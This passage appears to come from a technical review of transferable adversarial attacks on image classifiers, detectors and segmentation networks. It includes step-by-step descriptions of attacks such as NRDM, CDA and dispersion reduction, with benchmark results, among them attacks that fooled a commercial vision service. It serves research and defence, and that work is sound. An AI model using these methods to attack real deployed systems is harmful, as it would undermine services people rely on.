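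One comparison in the 2020 paper suggests that removing the label alone does little to improve transfer. Naseer and colleagues tested feature scattering, which needs no label but maximises a distance between logits. Inception-v4's accuracy was 64.2% under this attack and 5.9% under the conv3.3 attack. The two attacks also measure distance differently, so layer depth is not the only possible explanation for the gap.

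Even among surrogates trained with labels, the training method affects transfer. The same paper compared two ResNet-50 surrogates trained on labelled images, one ordinary and one trained to resist adversarial examples on a subset of ImageNet. Feature attacks on the robust version transferred better to Inception-ResNet-v2.

### How label training narrows late features

Zhang and colleagues justified their choice of intermediate layers by citing *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, a 2014 paper by Yosinski and colleagues. The paper studies feature reuse, in which researchers take layers from a network trained on one task and train new layers on top of them for another. Yosinski and colleagues moved layers between networks trained on different halves of the ImageNet classes and found that early layers were more general than late ones.

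Kornblith, Chen and colleagues showed in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) that the degree of specialisation can change while the labels stay the same. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, eight times each. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on the last features for each of eight other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the losses.

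| Training loss | ImageNet | Pet breeds | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 92.0 | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 92.9 | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 91.1 | 45.4 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 84.7 | 21.8 | 15.3 |

Cosine softmax, which compares only the directions of the features and class weights, scored 0.9 points higher than cross-entropy on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on car models. It scored less than one point lower on pets, probably because ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so its labels already require some of the distinctions that the pet dataset tests.

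Kornblith and colleagues attributed the poorer transfer to class separation, which is high when features vary much less within classes than between them. Higher separation was associated with better ImageNet accuracy but less reusable features. Networks trained with different losses had very similar early and middle layers, and differed consistently only in about the last third. Retraining all the layers on the new tasks removed most of the disadvantage. Average accuracy was then 86.2% for networks first trained with cross-entropy and 85.1% for those first trained with cosine softmax. These results support the idea that late layers discard information that earlier layers still have.

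The extreme form of class separation is neural collapse, the tight clustering that Su and colleagues observed after long training. At its limit, each class shrinks to a single point:

$$h(x) = \mu_y \quad \text{for every training image } x \text{ of class } y.$$

A long-billed and a short-billed goldfinch would then have identical features, and no classifier trained on those features could tell them apart. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) reviews several studies in which more varied last-layer features were easier to reuse. It also cites work showing that collapse can destroy information that other tasks need.

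Collapse would also affect label-free attacks. If features collapsed fully, a distance between them would measure only movement from one class's point towards another's, even though its formula contains no label. Real networks collapse much less than this. The cosine softmax features were still enough to identify the correct car model, out of 196, for 36.7% of the cars, whereas guessing would give about 0.5%.

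These studies measured how well features can be reused and tested no attacks. Applying their results to adversarial transfer requires assuming that an attack through a layer mostly damages the distinctions the layer retains. An experiment could check this by running the same attacks on surrogates trained with each of the nine losses and comparing the damage to a car classifier.

### Gradient similarity and smoothness

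The first explanation, missing directions, is easiest to test by comparing gradients at the pixels. Let $\ell_F$ be the surrogate's loss and $\ell_G$ the victim's. If the attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss changes by approximately

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With a cosine of 1, the step is as good as one computed on the victim. With a cosine of 0.1 it has a tenth of the effect, and with a cosine of zero it has none, to a first approximation.

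The approximation fails if gradients change quickly from one point to the next. A model is $\beta$-smooth if the difference between its gradients at two points is never more than $\beta$ times the distance between them, so a small $\beta$ means a smoother model. *TRS* (2021) combines smoothness and gradient similarity into upper and lower bounds on transfer. For a targeted attack with a sufficiently small budget, the upper bound is

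$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model gives the target class on a clean image, and $B$ limits the size of the gradients. $S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients for any image and label. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between two such gradients. It appears because one perturbation has to fool both models, and the direction that best aligns with both gradients lies halfway between them.

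Suppose both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $B = 2$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The upper bound is then about 13% for $S = 0$ and 22% for $S = 1$. If the models are less smooth, with $\beta = 0.5$, the upper bound for $S = 0$ rises to 18%. The lower bound is roughly $C - k\sqrt{1-S'}$, where $S'$ is the lowest cosine for any image and label, and $C$ and $k$ are positive, so the guaranteed amount of transfer rises as the gradients become more similar.

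Dissimilar gradients alone don't prevent transfer, because two uneven decision boundaries can run close together even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. An experiment in *TRS* is consistent with this. Under 50 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients kept 0% accuracy, while one also trained for smoothness kept 50.5%. But the attack had full access to the ensemble, and smoothness can make each member harder to fool without affecting transfer. The bounds are also loose in practice, since a single unusual image can determine $S$ or $S'$.

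*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) examines an extreme case in which two networks compute the same function from different features. The surrogate outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The victim has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. $Q$ cancels in the victim's output, so any change to the pixels affects both outputs equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ directly to the features changes the surrogate's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the victim's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation of 512 features and $\delta$ is chosen to have the largest effect on the surrogate for its length, the effect on the victim is typically about 4% as large and equally likely to go in either direction.

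They found a similar contrast in ten ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Pixel perturbations transferred well, but perturbations added to the activations hardly transferred, with occasional exceptions at the earliest layer tested. A victim can therefore have quite different feature directions from the surrogate and still be vulnerable, as long as both models respond to the same pixel patterns. This is not evidence against feature losses, because attacks that use them still change pixels.

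The bounds in *TRS* don't apply directly when the label spaces differ. They compare $\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)$ with $\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)$ for the same label $y$, and count a transfer only if both models classify the clean image as $y$. An ImageNet model and a classifier of 200 bird species have no common label for most images. The approximation with $\cos\theta$ still works because each gradient can use its own model's label, and both gradients are vectors in the same pixel space.

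In the earlier bird example, the surrogate's feature gradient was $(-0.670, 0.489, 0)$ for yellow plumage, red breast and bill length, while the victim used only bill length. An attack on this victim should shorten the bill, which gives the feature direction $(0,0,-1)$. If each feature responds to separate pixel patterns, the cosine between the pixel gradients is zero. With the overlap of 0.3 between plumage and bill length, it is

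$$\cos\theta = \frac{0.3 \times 0.670}{\sqrt{0.670^2 + 0.489^2}} \approx 0.24.$$

A small step along the surrogate's gradient would then raise the victim's loss about a quarter as fast as a step along the victim's own gradient. The cosine would be higher with more overlap, even though the categories would be just as different. Two models with the same categories can also have a low cosine if they recognise them from different patterns. This may partly explain why Richards and colleagues found no simple relationship between the number of shared classes and the success of ordinary PGD.

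## Classification losses changed to improve transfer

An attacker can keep the label and the class head and still change how the loss weighs the classes. The attack in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, usually called CDA, does this by comparing the surrogate's logits before and after the perturbation. Some targeted attacks instead drop the softmax from the loss or flatten the probabilities.

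### How CDA trains its generator

CDA uses a perturbation generator and a pretrained classifier whose weights stay fixed. The paper calls the classifier a "discriminator", a term from generative adversarial networks, where two networks train against each other. In CDA only the generator learns. Its training repeats five steps:

1. Pass a batch of unlabelled images through the generator, which may change them by any amount.
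2. Clip every pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the original.
3. Run the clean and the clipped images through the classifier, and take its top class for each clean image as the label $y$.
4. Compute the loss from the two sets of logits.
5. Adjust the generator's weights to raise the loss.

CDA is label-dependent because $y$ is a pseudo-label. The paper lists it as "label agnostic" because nobody has to label the training images.

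Write $a$ for the clean image's logits and $a'$ for the perturbed image's. The loss, relativistic cross-entropy, is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the differences $a' - a$:

$$R = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}} = -(a'_y - a_y) + \log \sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}$$

The loss rises when the perturbation lowers the label's logit relative to the other logits. The perturbation doesn't affect the clean logits, so they count as constants, and the derivation for ordinary cross-entropy carries over with $r$ in place of the probabilities $p$:

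$$\nabla_{a'} R = r - e_y, \qquad r_k = \frac{e^{a'_k - a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a'_j - a_j}}$$

Before any perturbation $a' = a$, so every difference is zero and $r_k = 1/K$ for all $K$ classes. Suppose a confident classifier gives an image the logits $(10, 0, 0)$. The true-class entry of the gradient is about $-0.00009$ under cross-entropy and $-0.667$ under the relativistic loss. (A generator with random initial weights already alters the image, so its training starts near these values and not exactly at them.)

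For the goldfinch photograph in the three-feature example, the relativistic loss gives

$$\nabla_h R = \tfrac{1}{3}(-2,2,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2,0,0) \approx (-1.333,\ 0.667,\ 0).$$

The cross-entropy gradient was $(-0.670, 0.489, 0)$. The new gradient is almost twice as long, but its bill-length component is still zero. The entries of $r - e_y$ sum to zero, like those of $p - e_y$, so the feature gradient is still a combination of differences between class weights.

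### Whether stronger gradients explain the gain

The relativistic loss improves transfer. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* trained a generator on paintings against ResNet-152. Replacing cross-entropy with the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121, with similar gains on the other two victim models. Both versions used pseudo-labels, so the gain did not come from removing labels.

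The paper attributes the gain to stronger gradients and supports this with a loose proof sketch. The published version compares $e^{a'_y - a_y}$ with $e^{a'_y}$, and then the corresponding sums for the other classes. The comparison works only if the label's clean logit is positive and the others are mostly negative. Adding 20 to every logit changes neither loss, but the inequality for the other classes then fails.

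A better argument exists for pseudo-labels. Dividing the top and bottom of $r_y$ by the label's own term gives

$$r_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{(a'_k - a'_y) + (a_y - a_k)}}.$$

If $y$ is the surrogate's top class for the clean image, $a_y - a_k$ is never negative. Then $r_y$ is at most the perturbed image's probability $p'_y$, so the true-class entry is at least as large in magnitude under the relativistic loss as under cross-entropy. This can fail with human labels. For example, if the first class is correct but the clean logits are $(0, 10, 0)$, the true-class entry starts at about $-1$ under cross-entropy and $-0.667$ under the relativistic loss.

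Larger gradients still wouldn't explain better transfer. The paper measured gradient sizes over ten steps of MI-FGSM on 100 images, but that attack discards the gradient's scale. The generators were trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the overall scale matters little there too.

The relativistic loss can divide weight among the wrong classes differently from cross-entropy. In the goldfinch example, cross-entropy gives the robin 73% of the weight on wrong classes, whereas the relativistic loss initially splits that weight equally between robin and jay. Later in the attack, $r_k$ is proportional to $p'_k / p_k$, the factor by which the perturbation has multiplied the probability of class $k$. A class that was unlikely at the start can therefore gain weight quickly, so the attack depends less on which wrong classes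 the surrogate originally assigned the highest probabilities.

The relativistic loss also changes how much each image contributes to generator training. If a batch contains the goldfinch, with logits $(2, 1, 0)$, and an image with logits $(10, 0, 0)$, the goldfinch's true-class gradient entry under cross-entropy is about 3,700 times as large as the other image's, which therefore contributes almost nothing to the generator's update. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to images the generator already fools and the least to those it is furthest from fooling. Under the relativistic loss, both entries start at $-0.667$. With 1,000 classes they start at $-0.999$ and stay between that value and $-1$ as long as the perturbation lowers the label's logit relative to the average change.

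This imbalance is a more plausible cause of the gain than gradient size, but nobody seems to have tested its effect separately. One test would be to keep ordinary cross-entropy and rescale each image's gradient to the same length before averaging over the batch.

A similar loss with a confusingly similar name, relative cross-entropy, keeps the classes in balance throughout the attack. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. They subtract the average cross-entropy over all $K$ possible labels, which cancels the softmax term and leaves

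$$-z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k.$$

The loss was designed to push the true class as far down the surrogate's ranking as possible. Its logit gradient is always $1/K - e_y$, a value that the gradient of CDA's loss has only at the start.

### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

The generators trained on paintings against ResNet-152 transferred across image types, but not across label spaces. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports its headline result, a fooling rate of about 99% at a budget of 10, for generators trained against ImageNet classifiers.

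The paper also includes a harder test, in which the surrogate was ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the victims were ImageNet classifiers. The table gives fooling rates in percent at a budget of 10, with the ResNet-152 generator for comparison.

| Surrogate | Training images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | none | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
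| ChexNet | Chest X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| ChexNet | Paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| ChexNet | Comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152 | Paintings | 85.9 | not reported | 75.2 |

With paintings as training images, the attack lost 39 points on VGG-19 and 46 on DenseNet-121 when ChexNet replaced the ImageNet surrogate. The drop on DenseNet-121 is striking because ChexNet has the same architecture. The two surrogates also differ in architecture and in the images they learned from, so their different categories may not explain the whole loss.

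The generators beat random noise, though with chest X-rays the margin was only about four percentage points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The success rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion were achieved without knowledge of the victim's data or labels. However, they require a perturbation budget of 32, at which Gaussian noise alone fools VGG-19 61% of the time.

The choice of loss may have contributed little to these results, although no ChexNet generator was trained with ordinary cross-entropy for comparison. A classifier that only detects whether pneumonia is present has one difference between class weights, so cross-entropy and the relativistic loss push the features along the same line. The perturbation then affects the features of ImageNet classifiers only through pixel patterns that both models respond to. Medical classifiers often start from ImageNet weights, and if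 this one did, its early layers would respond to many of the same patterns as those of the victim models. Paintings and comics also worked better as training images than X-rays, which the paper describes as having little texture.

The supplement reports an experiment that comes closer to varying only the categories. It divides ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes, trains VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each, and tests perturbations on classes that the surrogate never saw. Perturbations made with the relativistic loss again transferred better than those made with cross-entropy. A better balance among the surrogate's classes can apparently help against a victim with other classes, even though it adds no new feature directions to the gradient.

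### The logit loss for targeted attacks

In a targeted attack on class $t$, the cross-entropy gradient at the target's logit is $-1 + p_t$, which fades as the attack succeeds. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, removed the softmax and simply maximised the target's logit:

$$L = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1, \qquad \nabla_h L = -w_t$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is constant. Adding the same constant to every logit changes this loss but not cross-entropy, so its feature gradients can span one more dimension, which makes little difference for a network like ResNet-50. With robin as the target, an attack using this loss adds red to the goldfinch but does not change its bill length.

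Zhao and colleagues tested the logit loss on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16, combining it with momentum, input diversity and gradient smoothing. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the targeted success rate after 20 steps was 26.9% with cross-entropy and 29.3% with the logit loss. After 300 steps, cross-entropy reached 42.6% and the logit loss 72.5%. Earlier studies had usually stopped at 20 steps or fewer, so they missed most of the difference.

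Zhang and colleagues found that in untargeted attacks with a fixed step size, more steps improved I-FGSM's transfer until it overtook FGSM. This complicates the idea that more steps cause overfitting. Transfer rose with the overall size of the perturbation, which supports the suspicion that I-FGSM transferred poorly in earlier comparisons partly because its perturbations were small.

The advantage of the logit loss depends on the target class. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the surrogate's second-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded more often than the logit loss (89.9% versus 83.8%). When they targeted the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, the logit loss succeeded more often (52.8% versus 25.1%). Weng and colleagues later found that the logit loss did better even for the second-ranked class, but they also found that its lead was larger for unlikely targets.

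### What the logit and margin losses repair

Both groups present vanishing gradients as the problem with cross-entropy. As with CDA, the sign step makes this explanation incomplete, and an experiment by Weng and colleagues provides a direct test. They divided all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which gives the feature gradient

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_k \hat{p}_k (w_k - w_t),$$

where $\hat{p}$ lists the flattened probabilities. A large $T$ makes them nearly equal. The class weights of the ImageNet networks add up to roughly zero, so the gradient becomes about $-w_t / T$, the logit loss's gradient divided by $T$. The table gives targeted success rates in percent after 300 steps.

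| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.5$ | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ (ordinary) | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 2$ | 67.7 | 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 10$ | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 20$ | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 13.9 |

At $T = 100$ the gradient is about a hundredth the size of the logit loss's, yet the success rate from ResNet-50 was 72.3%, practically the same as with the logit loss. The direction of the gradient must therefore matter more than its size. Once an ordinary cross-entropy attack has succeeded on the surrogate, most of the remaining probability belongs to the few classes that score closest to the target, and further steps mainly lower those scores. In another network, different classes may score closest to the target. A moderate temperature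 spreads the gradient over more classes, which would explain why $T = 5$ works better than either extreme when ResNet-50 is the surrogate.

The Carlini–Wagner margin loss fits this account. It maximises the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit, so it doesn't saturate as cross-entropy does, but it puts all the weight on one other class. Zhao and colleagues found it consistently worse than the logit loss and suggested that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit. However, $T = 5$ succeeds while suppressing many classes at once, which suggests that the problem is instead the concentration on one class.

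They also tested Po+Trip, an earlier loss whose gradient grows as the attack proceeds. It sometimes did worse than cross-entropy against victim models unlike any of the surrogates, which they attributed to steps that were too large. But every loss in the comparison used sign steps of the same fixed size, so this can't be the reason either.

One of the losses that Weng and colleagues tried does reach features that the class head ignores. It maximises the cosine between the features and the target's weights. To raise a cosine, an attacker can increase the features that point along $w_t$ or shrink all the others. For the goldfinch with robin as the target, the direction of steepest improvement is

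$$\frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(\frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|} - \cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right) \approx (-0.148,\ 0.593,\ -0.148),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_t$. The attack now shortens the bill, though no class depends on it. A label in the loss therefore doesn't by itself confine the gradient to class differences. Combined with $T = 5$, this loss raised success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 to 82.4%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the cosine alone succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, and Weng and colleagues had no explanation. All their victims in these tests had ImageNet's classes, so whether the extra directions help against other categories is unknown.

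A higher temperature also improves transfer when the attack uses a generator. When Weng and colleagues trained generators for ten target classes against ResNet-50, raising $T$ from 1 to 5 increased the average success rate on four other ImageNet models from 76.0% to 90.2%. But the best temperature varies with the surrogate, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) replaces it with logit normalisation, which also outperforms the logit loss.

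Zhao and colleagues tested one victim whose labels differed from ImageNet's, Google's commercial image recognition service. They computed perturbations on four ImageNet models together and counted labels similar to the target as matches. Targeted attacks succeeded on 18 of 100 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 51 with either loss, so the logit loss improved only targeted transfer.

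Changing only the classification loss has had limited success between very different architectures. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that when attack images were made on ResNet-50 with the logit loss, a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, classified 2.7% of them as the target. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the average success rate over the surrogate and twelve other models and defences was 14.8% for the logit loss and 14.5% for the losses of Weng and colleagues. It was 37.7% for an attack that kept the target label but mixed clean images' features into the surrogate's layers.

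## Feature-distance attacks computed image by image

Feature-distance attacks maximise a feature loss instead of a classification loss. In 2018, Naseer and colleagues proposed the neural representation distortion method (NRDM), which disturbs the conv3.3 layer of VGG-16. In 2020, Naseer and colleagues renamed it self-supervised perturbation (SSP) and used it mainly to train a defence.

### NRDM and SSP step by step

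For each image, NRDM works as follows:

1. Compute the features $h_\ell(x)$ of the clean image and store them.
2. Add random noise to the image.
3. Compute the features of the changed image $x'$ and their distance from the stored ones.
4. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the distance.
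5. Clip every pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, up to 100 times.

The step size is unusually large. With a budget of 16, two consecutive steps in the same direction take a pixel to its limit, wherever the noise put it. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step returns the pixel to its original value. I-FGSM's steps in the same study were a tenth as large, so NRDM probably uses more of its budget.

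SSP has a separate step size and allows other measures of distance, such as cosine similarity. Otherwise the two algorithms are the same, and their papers report identical scores for two of the victim models.

### Why the attack needs a random start

Let $d = h(x') - h(x)$ be the displacement of the features. With $A$ again standing for the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, the squared distance has the gradients

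$$\nabla_h \|d\|^2 = 2d, \qquad \nabla_x \|d\|^2 = 2A^{\top}d.$$

At the clean image $d = 0$, so both gradients are zero and the attack can't start without the noise. NRDM's algorithm uses the unsquared distance, whose gradient is undefined at the clean image. Everywhere else, that gradient has the same direction as $2A^{\top}d$ and differs only in length, which the sign step discards.

Suppose the noise displaces the goldfinch's features by $(0.1, -0.1, 0.2)$. The feature gradient is then $(0.2, -0.2, 0.4)$. Its largest component is for bill length, where the cross-entropy gradient was zero. But the feature gradient doesn't depend on where any decision boundary lies. Here it makes the bird yellower and less red, so the surrogate becomes more confident that it is a goldfinch. It also lengthens the bill, which doesn't help against a victim that classifies a bill as short when the feature is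 below 0.5. If the noise had displaced the features in the opposite direction, the attack would fool both models once the displacement had grown to more than two and a half times its initial size.

The random start has less influence as the attack continues. If the features respond linearly to the pixels, a plain gradient step of size $s$, without the sign or clipping, gives

$$d_{t+1} = (I + 2s\,AA^{\top})\,d_t.$$

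Repeating this multiplication favours the feature directions that pixel changes move most easily. In the earlier example, plumage and bill length had an overlap of 0.3 in $AA^{\top}$, so the easiest change is to raise or lower both together. After ten steps with $s = 0.5$, the displacement changes from $(0.1, -0.1, 0.2)$ to roughly the proportions $(6, -1, 6.2)$. The noise mainly determines whether the two features rise or fall. The direction depends on how the surrogate responds to pixels, not on its class weights, which may help explain why the choice of surrogate matters so much for this attack.

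### Results on other classifiers

Naseer and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16 with a budget of 16 and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the victim models' accuracy in percent.

| Victim | No attack | MI-FGSM | DIM | NRDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 95.3 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 24.9 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
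| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarially trained | 90.2 | 42.5 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 96.9 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 75.3 |

NRDM was the strongest of the three attacks against ordinary networks with a different architecture. DIM did better against VGG-19, the network most similar to the surrogate, and against the two ensemble adversarially trained models, which were also trained on adversarial examples computed on other networks. The 2018 paper attributes DIM's success against the adversarially trained models to its use of decision-boundary information.

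Tuning may also have mattered. In the 2020 tests by Naseer and colleagues, the hardest of these victims had 58.0% accuracy under SSP and 53.7% under DIM, a gap of about 4 points, down from 19.

The label-free attack, NRDM, also seems to move images further from their original class. The correct class was still among Inception-ResNet-v2's five highest-scoring classes for 23.0% of the images under NRDM and 43.8% under DIM. The 2020 paper attributes the difference to label-dependent attacks, which tend to push an image into a neighbouring category.

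NRDM ran for up to 100 steps, while MI-FGSM and DIM ran for ten. In a separate test on Inception-v3, the two label-dependent attacks reached their full strength within ten steps, whereas NRDM kept improving. This test only partly settles whether the unequal step counts affected the comparison. If the step size shrank as the number of steps grew, as in the paper's formula for I-FGSM, the additional steps did not let pixel values change any further.

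Momentum and input diversity barely changed NRDM's results. With both added, Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy fell from 13.6% to 12.7%, while ResNet-152's rose slightly. For cross-entropy attacks, the same additions lowered Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy from 87.2% under I-FGSM to 19.7% under DIM. The feature loss may not have the weakness that these methods correct, or NRDM's large steps may already correct it.

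NRDM was not the stronger attack in every setting. On CIFAR-10, with a small network as the surrogate, it reduced a ResNet's accuracy to 24.0%, while MI-FGSM reduced it to 16.6%. Smoothing the images also weakened NRDM more than DIM. The strongest smoothing tested raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 5.1% to 24.0% under NRDM, but only from 12.9% to 15.8% under DIM.

### Flattening the features

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, proposed an attack that makes the features more alike. They compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it are hard to make out. Dispersion reduction, or DR, minimises the standard deviation of all the values in a middle layer. For $n$ features with mean $\bar h$, the gradient is

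$$\nabla_h\,\mathrm{Std}(h) = \frac{h - \bar h\,\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(h)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The clean features already vary, so this gradient isn't zero at the clean image and the attack needs no random start.

For the goldfinch, with features $(1, 0.5, 1)$, lowering the standard deviation changes the features in the direction $(-0.289, 0.577, -0.289)$. The attack removes yellow, adds red and shortens the bill, and noise doesn't affect the direction. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the optimum is a layer whose values are all equal. Setting all three of the goldfinch's features to their mean gives $(0.83, 0.83, 0.83)$, where the surrogate scores goldfinch and robin equally. A victim with a bill-length threshold of 0.5 would still output its original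 label, because flattening moves each feature only as far as the mean.

Lu and colleagues also explain why flattening tends to hurt recognition. If a later unit, such as a logit, is a weighted sum of the features with weights $w$, a small step of size $s$ changes it by

$$-s\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,h)}{\mathrm{Std}(h)}.$$

A unit usually responds strongly when the features are high where its weights are high, so the covariance is positive and the response falls. This applies to any unit that detects something useful, whether or not it represents a class. A lower response doesn't guarantee an error, because the responses for competing classes may fall too.

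### From classifiers to detection and segmentation

Mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, combines how many objects a model finds with how often its detections are right. Naseer and colleagues counted a detected box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. NRDM perturbations from VGG-16 lowered the score of the detector RetinaNet from 53.78 to 5.16 at a budget of 16. They also lowered the pixel accuracy of SegNet, a segmentation network tested on driving scenes, from 79.70% to 32.59%. The attack did not use either network's loss or labels.

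These two tests included no label-dependent attack. The 2020 paper by Naseer and colleagues compares SSP with one, CDA, on the detector Mask R-CNN. At a budget of 16, SSP lowered the score from 59.5 to 9.7, and the ImageNet-trained version of CDA lowered it to 8.1. At a budget of 8, SSP did slightly better, lowering it to 31.8 against CDA's 35.2. CDA was therefore about as effective as SSP across tasks, although it had the benefit of a trained generator.

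Lu and colleagues compared the attacks more evenly by giving the label-dependent ones the same number and size of steps as DR. The table shows some of their results on images from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. DeepLabv3 is a segmentation network, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

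| Attack | Steps | Step size | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 20 | 1 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 32.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 100 | 4 | 19.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 19.9 |
| DIM | 20 | 1 | 26.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 30.3 |
| DIM | 100 | 4 | 20.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 21.2 |
| DR | 100 | 4 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 17.2 |

When both attacks use the same number and size of steps, DR's lead over MI-FGSM shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.5 against RetinaNet, and MI-FGSM is slightly ahead against YOLOv3. Much of the apparent benefit of DR's label-free loss came from taking more and larger steps.

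The paper's overall figures hide part of this effect. Over 30 detection tests, it reports an average score of 12.8 under DR and 16.7 under the best rival, TI-DIM, which adds gradient smoothing to DIM. The 16.7 matches TI-DIM's average over both step settings. With 100 steps alone, TI-DIM averages 14.7, so DR's lead is about two points. DR still did best in 25 of the 30 detection tests and 11 of the 12 segmentation tests.

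Two other results differ from what earlier experiments suggested. Longer runs improved all the attacks against detectors, with no sign of overfitting. DR also worked well with Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 as source models, although Naseer and colleagues had found these kinds of network hard to distort enough. DR lowered RetinaNet's score to 6.8 when computed on ResNet-152, compared with 8.8 for DIM with matched steps.

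Developers commonly build detection and segmentation networks on a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, as Naseer and colleagues point out. An attack on the features of an ImageNet classifier may therefore succeed against these networks partly because they compute similar features.

Lu and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial vision service, using 100 images per task. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the service kept its original image labels for 23% of the images under DR, compared with 41% under MI-FGSM and 39% under DIM. Its word recognition fell to 4.1% under DR and about 16% under the other two. DR used a different optimiser here, while MI-FGSM and DIM kept their default settings, so these gaps may again be partly due to the optimisation.

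### Overexciting the features without any images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The original method, UAP, builds the pattern from training images by repeatedly changing the surrogate's predictions, so it is label-dependent. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, needed neither labels nor images. They fed the perturbation itself into the network and made the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible:

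$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_i \log \bar{l}_i(\delta),$$

where $\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ is the average activation at layer $i$. Because of the logarithm, doubling a weak layer's response counts as much as doubling a strong layer's, so no single layer can dominate. When this pattern is added to a photograph, the hope is that the spurious activations drown out the useful ones.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) introduced the successor, GD-UAP, in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. It replaces the average activation with the length of each layer's feature vector. An optional version also adds the pattern to Gaussian noise with roughly the brightness and range of real images, since a pattern that activates the network strongly on its own may have little effect when added to a photograph. This raised the fooling rate on VGG-16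 from 45.5% to 63.1% at a budget of 10. Across six ImageNet networks, the mean fooling rate was 69.2% on the surrogate and 45.1% on the others. Random noise of the same size had fooling rates of 8% to 13%.

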